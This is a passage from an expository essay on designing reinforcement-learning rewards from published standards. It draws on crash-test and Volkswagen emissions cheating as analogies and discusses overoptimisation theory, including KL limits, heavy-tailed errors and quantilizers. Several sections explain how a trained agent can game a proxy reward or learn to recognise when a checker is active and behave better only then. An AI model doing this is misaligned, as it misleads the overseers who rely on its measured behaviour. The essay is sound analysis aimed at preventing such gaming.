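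Many experts had also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because a shortfall with any one algorithm counts, some of the 15 may have made a reasonable choice for the algorithm they were using. But some losses were large. With the same algorithm, one expert's discarded reward kept agents fed for 138,092 steps, and the submitted one for 1,031.

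The main cause of invalid rewards was that experts scored how good each situation was and forgot that the scores add up. One expert gave the agent 0.3 points for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, since that was better than being both, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer who awards a point for every second of compliance with a clause makes the same mistake, even if the clause comes from a published standard, and this is how a car ends up following a slow lorry indefinitely.

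### A driving reward from 2026

Hand-set rewards remain in use. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a simulated car to follow a route and obey traffic lights. Their reward has five weighted parts, for progress, route-following, speed, smoothness and traffic rules, plus separate amounts for arriving, crashing and running out of time. One table lists about 25 numbers, which Saleem and Kim call "hand-set implementation constants". Another lists 25 weights, because the five parts have different weights in each of five training stages.

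A fixed schedule determines the changes between stages, so they aren't drift. For example, the weight for traffic rules rises from 0 to 1 as the routes get longer. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a small crash penalty, so that the car learns to move, and then raising it to its true value.

The constants allow a rough version of the parked-car test. In the final stage, a car that drives well along a straight road at the target speed of 6.5 metres per second earns about

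0.75 × 0.93 + 1.00 + 0.90 = 2.6 points

per step for progress, route-following and speed, and there are 20 steps a second. On a 125-metre route it covers half the distance in about 190 steps. If it then crashes, it has earned about 500 points and loses 60. A parked car gets up to one point per step for pointing along the route, and training ends the attempt after 130 steps, so it earns at most 130. Crashing halfway scores higher, as it did for seven of the nine older rewards.

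The flaw did little damage in this simulator. There were no pedestrians or other vehicles to hit, and arriving on such a route earns about 1,300 points, so the reward still favored avoiding crashes. The car reached its destination in 99% of test trips in the town where it trained. The same reward would be harder to defend on a road where the risk of a crash can't be eliminated.

The trained car did worse at traffic lights, running 347 of the 986 red lights it met across eight simulated towns. The penalty for running one is 8 points, about what the car earns in three steps, or 0.15 seconds. Waiting only postpones later rewards, but at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a five-second wait reduces their value by 63%. The penalty may be too small, but it is hard to be sure because the table of constants omits the bonuses for stopping correctly and moving off on green. Even a detailed published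 table can therefore leave an outsider unable to reconstruct the reward.

"Hand-set" doesn't necessarily mean trial and error, and the table doesn't show how many agents Saleem and Kim trained before settling on these values. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write that most practitioners still use trial and error. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon landing. All of them could see which landing an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs of video clips. Six also got a score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences. Agents trained on the rewards from those six practitioners landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the study suggests that designers can tune a reward against a fixed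 record of preferences, which need not be a standard, without reacting to the latest agent.

Tuning the reward no longer requires a person either. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), Li, Tan and Wang used a language model to write reward code. A separate program used that code to train a policy and measure its success, and the language model read the results and wrote the next batch. It could not alter the measure of success, so every revision had to improve the same number. This limits drift when a good measure exists, as it does for closing a door with a robot hand. But a measure used to select the best of many candidate rewards is no longer a held-out check.

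### Room to drift within a standard

Standards can also drift, because standards bodies revise their texts. But a body such as MITRE logs and dates each revision, so a developer can state which version the reward uses. A standards body may still change a clause because a whole industry finds it expensive, as the shipowners' campaign over lifeboats showed. Public revision therefore reduces the influence of interested parties but does not remove it.

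Slow revision preserves a standard's mistakes as well as its lessons, as happened with the Board of Trade's lifeboat table. Developers who use a standard can add a stricter requirement of their own before the next revision, as long as they label it as theirs. That requirement won't be independent of the developers, as the published clauses are, but the label lets outsiders see that it isn't part of the standard.

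A more serious objection is that the reward can drift when designers change which clauses they use and how much each one counts. If a standard has ten clauses, and a designer gives each a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, about 11 times as many rewards as Booth and colleagues tested. The choice of thresholds adds more, as the speed limits and distance factors in the Highway Code experiment showed. A designer could train agents on dozens of these combinations, keep the one that looked best, and truthfully say that every version came from the same unchanged standard, even though the reward had drifted as freely as any hand-tuned one.

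Designers can limit this by choosing and publishing the clauses, thresholds and weights before they train anything. They will often have to revise them, because first guesses at weights tend to be poor, but outsiders can then at least see what changed and ask why.

Sometimes no standard contains a clause that suits the reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, contain no definition of safe driving that a reward could use. The prevailing comfort standard assesses vibration in passengers' spines, which is little help in deciding how sharply to brake. Designers therefore set many of the penalties in driving rewards by hand.

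### Publishing and freezing a hand-tuned reward

If publication and fixed versions provide most of the benefits of a standard, a developer could get those benefits without one. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes something close to this. A Reward Report would record what a system optimises, which measures its designers considered and why they chose the ones they used. It would also set out when the designers must update it, and third parties could audit it. Gilbert and colleagues want these reports to be "living documents", so their proposal is closer to version control, in which every change leaves a dated record, than to a permanent freeze.

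With version control, people can still correct mistakes. For example, the 2021 version of Knox and colleagues' checks treated a missing consideration as a warning sign, while the journal version treats it as a definite flaw. Both versions are public, so anyone who applies the checks can say which one they used.

The table compares a standard-based reward with a hand-tuned one whose developer has published and frozen the full code. We assume that the user of the standard has published only the clause names.

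| Benefit | Hand-tuned, published and frozen | Standard-based, with only the clauses named |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can recalculate the reward | Yes, if they also have records of the agent's behaviour | No, because the weights and checker are missing |
| The reward stays the same after a bad training run | Yes | The text does, but the weights may not |
| Critics have an independent text to cite | No | Yes |
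| People chose the requirements without seeing this agent | No | Yes for the clauses, not for the weights |
| The reward draws on failures outside the developer's experience | Only if the developer looked for them | Yes, where the clauses record such failures |

The benefits in the first two rows come from publication and version control. The other three come mainly from the standard, and a developer can't get them by freezing a reward, because freezing also preserves any earlier drift. If the expert whose final reward kept agents fed for only 1,031 steps had published and frozen it, outsiders could have checked every number and confirmed that nothing had changed since, but the reward wouldn't have kept the agents fed any longer.

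Developers can combine the two approaches by taking clauses from a standard and publishing the thresholds, weights and checker under version control. A fairer test of what the standard contributes would compare this reward with a hand-tuned one that has equally complete records. Comparing it with a private, constantly changing reward would credit the standard with benefits that come from keeping good records.

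## How published tests have been gamed and how it was found out

Publishing a standard lets outsiders check a developer's work, but it also shows the developer exactly what the test will measure. Some car manufacturers used that knowledge to strengthen the side of the car that a crash test hit, and did less for the other side. Volkswagen used it to write software that recognised an emissions test.

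### The side that hit the barrier

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires a car to do well in its tests, but buyers consult the ratings, so manufacturers, as IIHS puts it, "design vehicles with our tests in mind". IIHS buys the cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared one.

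In 1995 IIHS began driving cars at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a barrier that overlapped 40% of their width on the driver's side. Nearly every car eventually earned a good rating, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits something. The structures that absorb a crash are mostly in the middle half of a car's front end. When only the corner hits a tree or pole, the force bypasses these structures and goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

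In 2012 IIHS therefore added a small overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, again on the driver's side. Engineers measure how far the damaged structure intrudes into the cabin, the forces on a dummy in the driver's seat, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. At first only about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

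IIHS had chosen the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Even so, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
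|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more |

In the RAV4, the passenger's door opened, which could throw a person out of the car. In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

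Six of the seven vehicles got a lower rating on the passenger side, but only four had a large structural difference between the two sides, so the count of six overstates how many manufacturers had favoured the driver. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side a little more in any car.

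Visual inspection would have caught only two of these cars. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right, but the CX-5 and the Forester looked symmetrical. IIHS thinks the manufacturers of the CX-5 and the Forester probably used a different material, or a few extra millimetres of material, on the driver's side only.

IIHS also ran its older 40% overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, suggested that this was because manufacturers sell many of these models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the right-hand side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 therefore protected both sides in the older test, but only the driver's side in the small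 overlap test, which IIHS had been running only on that side. Two vehicles are a small sample, but a general lack of care for passengers doesn't easily explain this difference within a single model.

The institute shares the blame with the manufacturers. David Zuby, then its chief research officer, said of the focus on the driver's side that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term", if it meant improving more vehicles quickly. That was sensible when engineering time was limited. But the rating gave manufacturers no reason to work on the passenger's side later, and four years after the test began, some still had not.

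### One gap closes and another appears

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made a good or acceptable one a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS (2017) reports that of the 13 midsize cars in the first group, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had a poor or marginal score for structure. The comparison with the seven SUVs is loose because these cars were newer and of a different type, but Mueller saw a response to the earlier trial. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," she said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), adding that many cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test. Most vehicles now do well on both sides, and since 2024 IIHS has combined the two results into one rating.

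The next gap was in back-seat protection. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver in its 40% overlap test. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) covers 15 small SUVs, all rated good in the original version of the test. In the new version, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. Among those rated poor was the Tucson, the only vehicle to earn a good rating in the 2016 passenger-side trial. IIHS has since changed how it scores shoulder belt position, which lowered the one acceptable vehicle, the RAV4, to marginal.

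In vehicles from 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back is 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front. Front seats gained airbags, and belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then give a little to protect the chest, so the gap doesn't mean that back seats became more dangerous. Manufacturers fitted these features less often in the back, where the older test had no dummy.

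A test can also lag in severity. Nearly all current designs earn a good rating in the side-impact test that IIHS introduced in 2003, but most of the fatal side crashes in these cars are more violent than that test. In 2021 IIHS raised the barrier's weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. Energy grows with weight and with the square of speed, so the new test involves

(4,200 × 37²) ÷ (3,300 × 31²) = 1.81

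times the energy of the old one.

### Whether the test saved lives

The gaps would matter less if the test had still made cars safer, and it probably did. IIHS researchers took police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and calculated how often the driver died. They adjusted the results for the type and weight of the vehicle and for the driver's demographics. IIHS reports these reductions in the driver's risk of death, compared with vehicles that had a poor rating:

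| Driver-side rating | Lower risk of death |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% |
| Acceptable | 11% |
| Marginal | 5% |

The figures cover all frontal crashes, because federal crash records aren't detailed enough to identify small overlap crashes. The benefit in small overlap crashes, which the test imitates, is likely to be much larger. If they cause a quarter of the deaths, and the stronger structures help only in those crashes, a 12% reduction overall means a 48% reduction in small overlap crashes (0.12 ÷ 0.25). This is a rough upper estimate, since a stronger cabin should help in other crashes too.

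IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and vehicles with good ratings may differ from the rest in ways the adjustments missed. For example, newer designs tend to have better ratings and may also have better belts. The one-point difference between good and acceptable could easily be chance. If it is real, nearly all of the benefit came from moving cars out of the two lowest ratings, and very little from moving them from acceptable to good.

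The study counted only drivers, so neglect of the passenger's side could not have reduced the 12%. The 2016 trial did not include older versions of the same SUVs, so it could not show whether the redesigns had helped passengers a little or not at all. Still, nothing suggests that strengthening the driver's side made passengers less safe. They missed a benefit that drivers received, but the test was still better than no test, even though manufacturers had partly gamed it.

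### Cars that recognised the test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and contribute to ozone pollution. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must submit results from official tests, including one in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The NOx limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

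Volkswagen admitted how it had cheated in a statement of facts that accompanied its guilty plea of January 2017 and was published by the Justice Department. In 2006, supervisors realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the new American emissions limits and still attract enough buyers. They had engineers write software that recognised the test by its published speed patterns, so that the car met the limits during a test and switched to much weaker emissions control on the road. When some engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

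Cheating had practical advantages for the company. Its larger engines injected a urea solution to clean their exhaust. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more boot space and longer intervals between services. On the smaller engines, the test mode put more stress on the exhaust system. Parts began to fail in 2012, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the cars start in road mode and added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it during a test on rollers. A supervisor approved this change in April 2013.

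That same spring, a team at West Virginia University was driving two of these cars around California, though nobody had set out to catch Volkswagen. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to a project timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Cars sold in the United States had to meet stricter limits, so they looked like a good example.

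Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers at a Californian government laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit about 0.04 g/km) | NOx on the road |
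|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The extra strain of hills and traffic can't easily explain these results, because car C drove the same kinds of route and mostly stayed within the limit. Cold starts normally raise emissions, but the laboratory test includes one, while the road trips began with a warm engine. None of the cars showed a fault code. On a further trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged about six times the limit, though it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

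Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. Such a small sample couldn't show how common the problem was, but even one car that passes comfortably in the laboratory and emits 15 times the limit on the road needs an explanation.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

Regulators took well over a year to get that explanation. After the study, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company blamed driving patterns and technical problems. It also presented a software update as an improvement, but the update added the steering-wheel check to cars already on the road.

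The regulators then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. About 590,000 cars had software that did this, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

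The case of the larger engines shows that a regulator can't rely on a company's assurances. In January 2015 CARB withheld approval for the 2016 models with these engines until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed them, confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this in March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Later that year CARB tested two models with driving patterns outside the official test. CARB (2015) told the company in a letter that these tests had exposed the same type of behaviour. Volkswagen denied it that day, but 17 days later Audi admitted that the engines had three undisclosed control functions, and conceded under questioning that one was illegal.

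The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would start screening cars for such software. Engineers at West Virginia University (2017) later found other diesel vehicles emitting 3 to 20 times the limit on the road, and noted that the United States still had no on-road emissions standard for cars.

Since 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass a test on public roads as part of the approval process. Work on the test had begun before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 km, and most of the European data came from members of the group that was drafting the new rules. Software can't match a road trip to a stored pattern of speeds as easily, because traffic, hills and weather vary. But manufacturers know the rules for the trip and can design for the range of conditions those rules allow. The road test is also no longer a held-out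 check once approval depends on it.

### Narrow compliance and deception

Both cases fit the definition of gaming, but the difference between them affects how to find gaming and what to do about it. Narrow compliance means meeting a test's conditions while neglecting its purpose elsewhere, whereas deception means detecting the test and behaving differently because of it.

Suppose h(x, s) is the harm in situation x, where s records whether there are signs of a test. With narrow compliance, s makes no difference. If a RAV4 hits a pole with its left front corner at 40 mph, the driver gets the protection that the rating promised, whether or not anyone is measuring. The harm is higher only in situations the test leaves out, such as a crash on the right. With deception, the harm differs in the same situation:

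h(x, no signs of a test) > h(x, signs of a test).

A Volkswagen could follow the same speeds with the same load and emit far more NOx simply because someone had turned the steering wheel.

Testers who want to find narrow compliance have to think of something that matters to the test's purpose and vary it. IIHS crash tests didn't show the weakness of back seats until IIHS put a dummy there. Testers can find deception by keeping the situation the same and removing the signs of a test. Testing cars bought from dealers isn't enough, because Volkswagen had put its test-detecting software in the cars it sold.

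The remedies differ too. When IIHS began to rate the passenger's side, manufacturers strengthened it, which should help passengers in real crashes. But if EPA had published a second pattern of speeds, Volkswagen could have added it to those its software recognised.

American law draws the line in a slightly different place. It prohibits a "defeat device", a function that weakens emissions control in conditions drivers can expect in normal use, unless it qualifies for an exception, such as protecting the engine from damage. A function that reduced cleaning on cold days because the official test took place in a warm room could therefore be illegal even if it didn't detect the test. This is sensible, because the pollution is the same and a regulator needn't prove what the engineers intended. The law also covers cases that are hard to classify from outside. Car C emitted ten times the limit on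 the mountain road, and we can't tell from the measurements alone whether its controls couldn't cope with the climb or its manufacturer had chosen to weaken them there.

An agent in training can develop either problem without anyone intending it. Narrow compliance is more likely, because a reward that covers only the driver's side gives the agent no reason to strengthen the other. Test detection develops only if the agent can tell when the checker is active and earns more reward by behaving differently when it is not. Suppose a car earns points for progress everywhere, but the checker can measure following distance only on roads with clear lane markings. Training will favour a car that keeps its distance where it sees lane markings and drives too close everywhere else, and its compliance score will be perfect.

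## How much optimisation a standard-based reward can bear

A car can't learn to keep its distance only where it sees lane markings until it has driven close elsewhere and gone unpunished. With light training, it might never do this often enough to learn the difference. The same standard can therefore work well as a reward under light training and fail under heavy training.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

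Researchers usually measure optimisation strength with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares an agent's behaviour before and after training. If Q(x) is the probability that the agent did x before training, and P(x) is the probability afterwards,

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

KL takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each behaviour has become and averages these values, weighting each by how often the trained agent now behaves that way. The result is in nats. Suppose a car used to stop at half of all amber lights and now stops at 90% of them. Its KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.37 nats. If it now always stopped, its KL would be 0.69 nats. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the agent does something it would never have done before.

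Developers can also optimise without any training, by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-n selection. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the agent's usual answers becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because all the other n − 1 answers have to score lower. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

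Picking the best of 10 answers amounts to 1.4 nats of optimisation, and picking the best of 1,000 amounts to 5.9. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds about 2.3 nats.

### Better, then worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the score on the true objective changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models, or proxies, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

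The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

- R = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n selection
- R = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

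For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks where 1 − 0.4d = 0, so d = 2.5 and KL is 6.25 nats.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With this proxy, a developer gets about four-fifths of the maximum benefit by choosing from 16 answers, and loses only 7% of that maximum by choosing from 40 times as many answers as at the peak. A worse proxy allows much less selection. If b is 0.5, the benefit peaks at about six answers and reaches only 0.5.

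For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = a ÷ b − 1, so a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7 nats to 20. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a lower b and almost the same a. If standards behave similarly, a developer who wants to train harder on a clause should first improve the checker.

KL is useful for comparing two stages of the same training run, but not for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to reach its peak gold score and to pass it. Part of the reason is that training can increase KL by changing habits that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, such as opening every answer with the same greeting. A small, well-aimed change can also matter a great deal while adding little KL. When they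 plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

These experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model had the same design as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their flaws. Real people might have disagreed with the proxies sooner. The researchers also warn that the curves may not hold for agents that can deliberately manipulate a proxy. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the general pattern recurs across newer training methods and model sizes, including methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

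### Knowing when to stop

The developer would like to stop when the true reward peaks, but can't identify that point from the proxy score, which keeps rising. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that doesn't require seeing the true reward.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies place every policy at a point in a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction, and policies further along it have higher returns. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, training that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and follow that face.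 The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may now fall.

The rule is to stop when

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible and ‖R‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. If θ is 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate falls below 17%.

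Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall. The rule therefore suits tasks where avoiding a decline matters more than achieving a high reward.

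The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a correct bound θ on the angle. If the true angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as it would have without early stopping. This is a problem for standards because no traffic code comes with an estimate of the angle between its clauses and good driving. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgement. A developer would then have to pay people to assess the agent's driving directly, at least on a sample of trips, before knowing how long to train on the code.

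A more common precaution is to subtract a penalty, β × KL, from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the agent had moved, whatever the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### Small changes with enormous rewards

A limit on KL divergence helps only if an agent has to move far from its original behaviour to exploit a flaw. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some flaws don't require this. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed under the original behaviour, the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and huge errors are common enough for the agent to exploit without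 moving far.

Suppose a car earns a point per metre, and a fault in the simulator occasionally credits it with a million metres at once. The untrained car triggers the fault on one trip in a billion. After training, it does so on one trip in 10,000. Its average reward rises by 100 points per trip, but its KL is only about

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 ÷ 0.000000001) = 0.001 nats.

On the other 9,999 trips it drives exactly as before, so its driving hasn't improved. If the tail is heavy enough, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

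If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit itself. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the errors do seem to be related to the true value. For example, a checker that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

The theorem shows that a bad policy with a tiny KL exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. They think future rewards could still be heavy-tailed, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, which is an argument for pass-or-fail clauses.

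### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation in a different way. Her agent, called a quantilizer, picks a random action from the top share q of some base distribution, such as the things people ordinarily do, rather than taking the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, that choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

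Suppose a developer ranks 1,000 recorded trips by human drivers on compliance with the traffic code, then has the car imitate one of the top 100 at random. The trips also cause harm that the code leaves out, averaging 2 points each, or 2,000 points in total. Even if the top 100 trips caused all of this harm, they would average only 20 points each. An optimiser has no such limit, because it might choose a single trip that causes terrible hidden harm, or generate one that no human ever made.

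Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the assumptions. If people's demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k, and hidden effects can be harmful but never beneficial, then

true reward ≥ proxy reward − k ÷ q,

with both rewards averaged over the quantilizer's choices. If hidden effects could also be hugely beneficial, the guarantee fails, because a modest average might combine disasters with windfalls and the top tenth might contain only the disasters. Plain imitation is then the only strategy with a guaranteed minimum.

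Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using people's recorded play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated creature was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the agent parked on the right-hand hill. In the third, pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1%. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the game where the guarantee applied.

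Developers of driving or medical systems could at least collect a base distribution, since people already do these jobs. The bigger difficulty is that most tasks involve many decisions. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that each decision can make an action several times more likely than it was under the base distribution, and these factors multiply. If a car makes ten successive choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under human driving. Ranking whole trips avoids this, but requires recordings of enough good trips to choose from.

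### What a threshold changes

Most clauses have a threshold, so a reward based on one can stop pushing an agent to change once it complies. UN Regulation No 157, for example, requires a gap of at least 26.7 metres to the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h. A pass-or-fail reward might give 1 point for any gap of at least that size and nothing for a smaller one. A gap of 27 metres then earns as much as one of 80, so the clause gives the car no reason to drop further back. A continuous reward might instead equal the gap divided by 26.7 metres. A gap of 80 metres would then earn about 3 points, and a car trained on this reward would keep gaining by dropping further back.

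The clause never gives a reward above 1, even when the simulator has a fault, and this limits the damage it can do as a target. Training on it also doesn't change good habits. If a car has learned from careful drivers to leave 40 metres, this training won't push it towards 80 or 27.

A reader makes a similar point about teachers in a comment on *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. If pay rises with every extra mark their students get, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. If pay depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test because they expect to pass anyway, though bad teachers will still teach to it. The reader accepts in a later reply that this argument requires teachers to care about real learning to some degree. An agent that began by imitating people starts with their habits, which play a comparable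 role, but only until keeping them reduces another part of its reward.

In practice, another part of the reward usually does. If the car also earns points for progress, and following more closely lets fewer vehicles cut in, it will close the gap from 40 metres to 27, the least the clause allows. The drafters meant that figure as a minimum, but it has become the car's normal distance. The reward sets no minimum for comfort, fuel economy or courtesy to other drivers, so training can sacrifice as much of them as progress requires.

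Optimisation also favours behaviour that passes because of measurement error. Suppose the sensor's readings vary around the true distance with a standard deviation of one metre. A car that keeps a gap of 26.2 metres, half a metre too short, will pass 31% of the time. If the sensor tends to overestimate the distance to dark vehicles, training will favour driving closer to them. A car that keeps a 40-metre gap would almost never benefit from such an error.

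Selecting programs that pass makes a checker's misses more of a problem. The code checker that Wu and colleagues trained missed about one in five vulnerable programs. If a developer generates ten vulnerable programs and the checker's misses are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%. A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't distinguish a clearly secure program from one that only just got past the checker. The best defence is probably a checker with a very low rate of false passes, such as a search for the name gets(), even if it covers fewer clauses.

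Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much random error dilutes a continuous score. If the true value and the error both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the share of any measured improvement that is real is

Var(true value) ÷ (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of the measured improvement is real. This kind of error slows progress but can't reverse it. The decline in their experiments must therefore have had another cause. They mainly attribute it to the learned reward model becoming outdated as the agent's answers change.

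Continuous scores do help an agent learn. As in the Highway Code experiment, an agent whose attempts all fail a clause learns nothing from comparing them. A compromise is to pay

min(g ÷ 26.7, 1),

which rises up to the threshold and is flat beyond it. A car with a five-metre gap then gains by moving back to ten, but a car that already complies gains nothing by going further. It may still settle at exactly 26.7 metres, so a cautious developer might train on 30 instead.

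### Medical answers graded against a list

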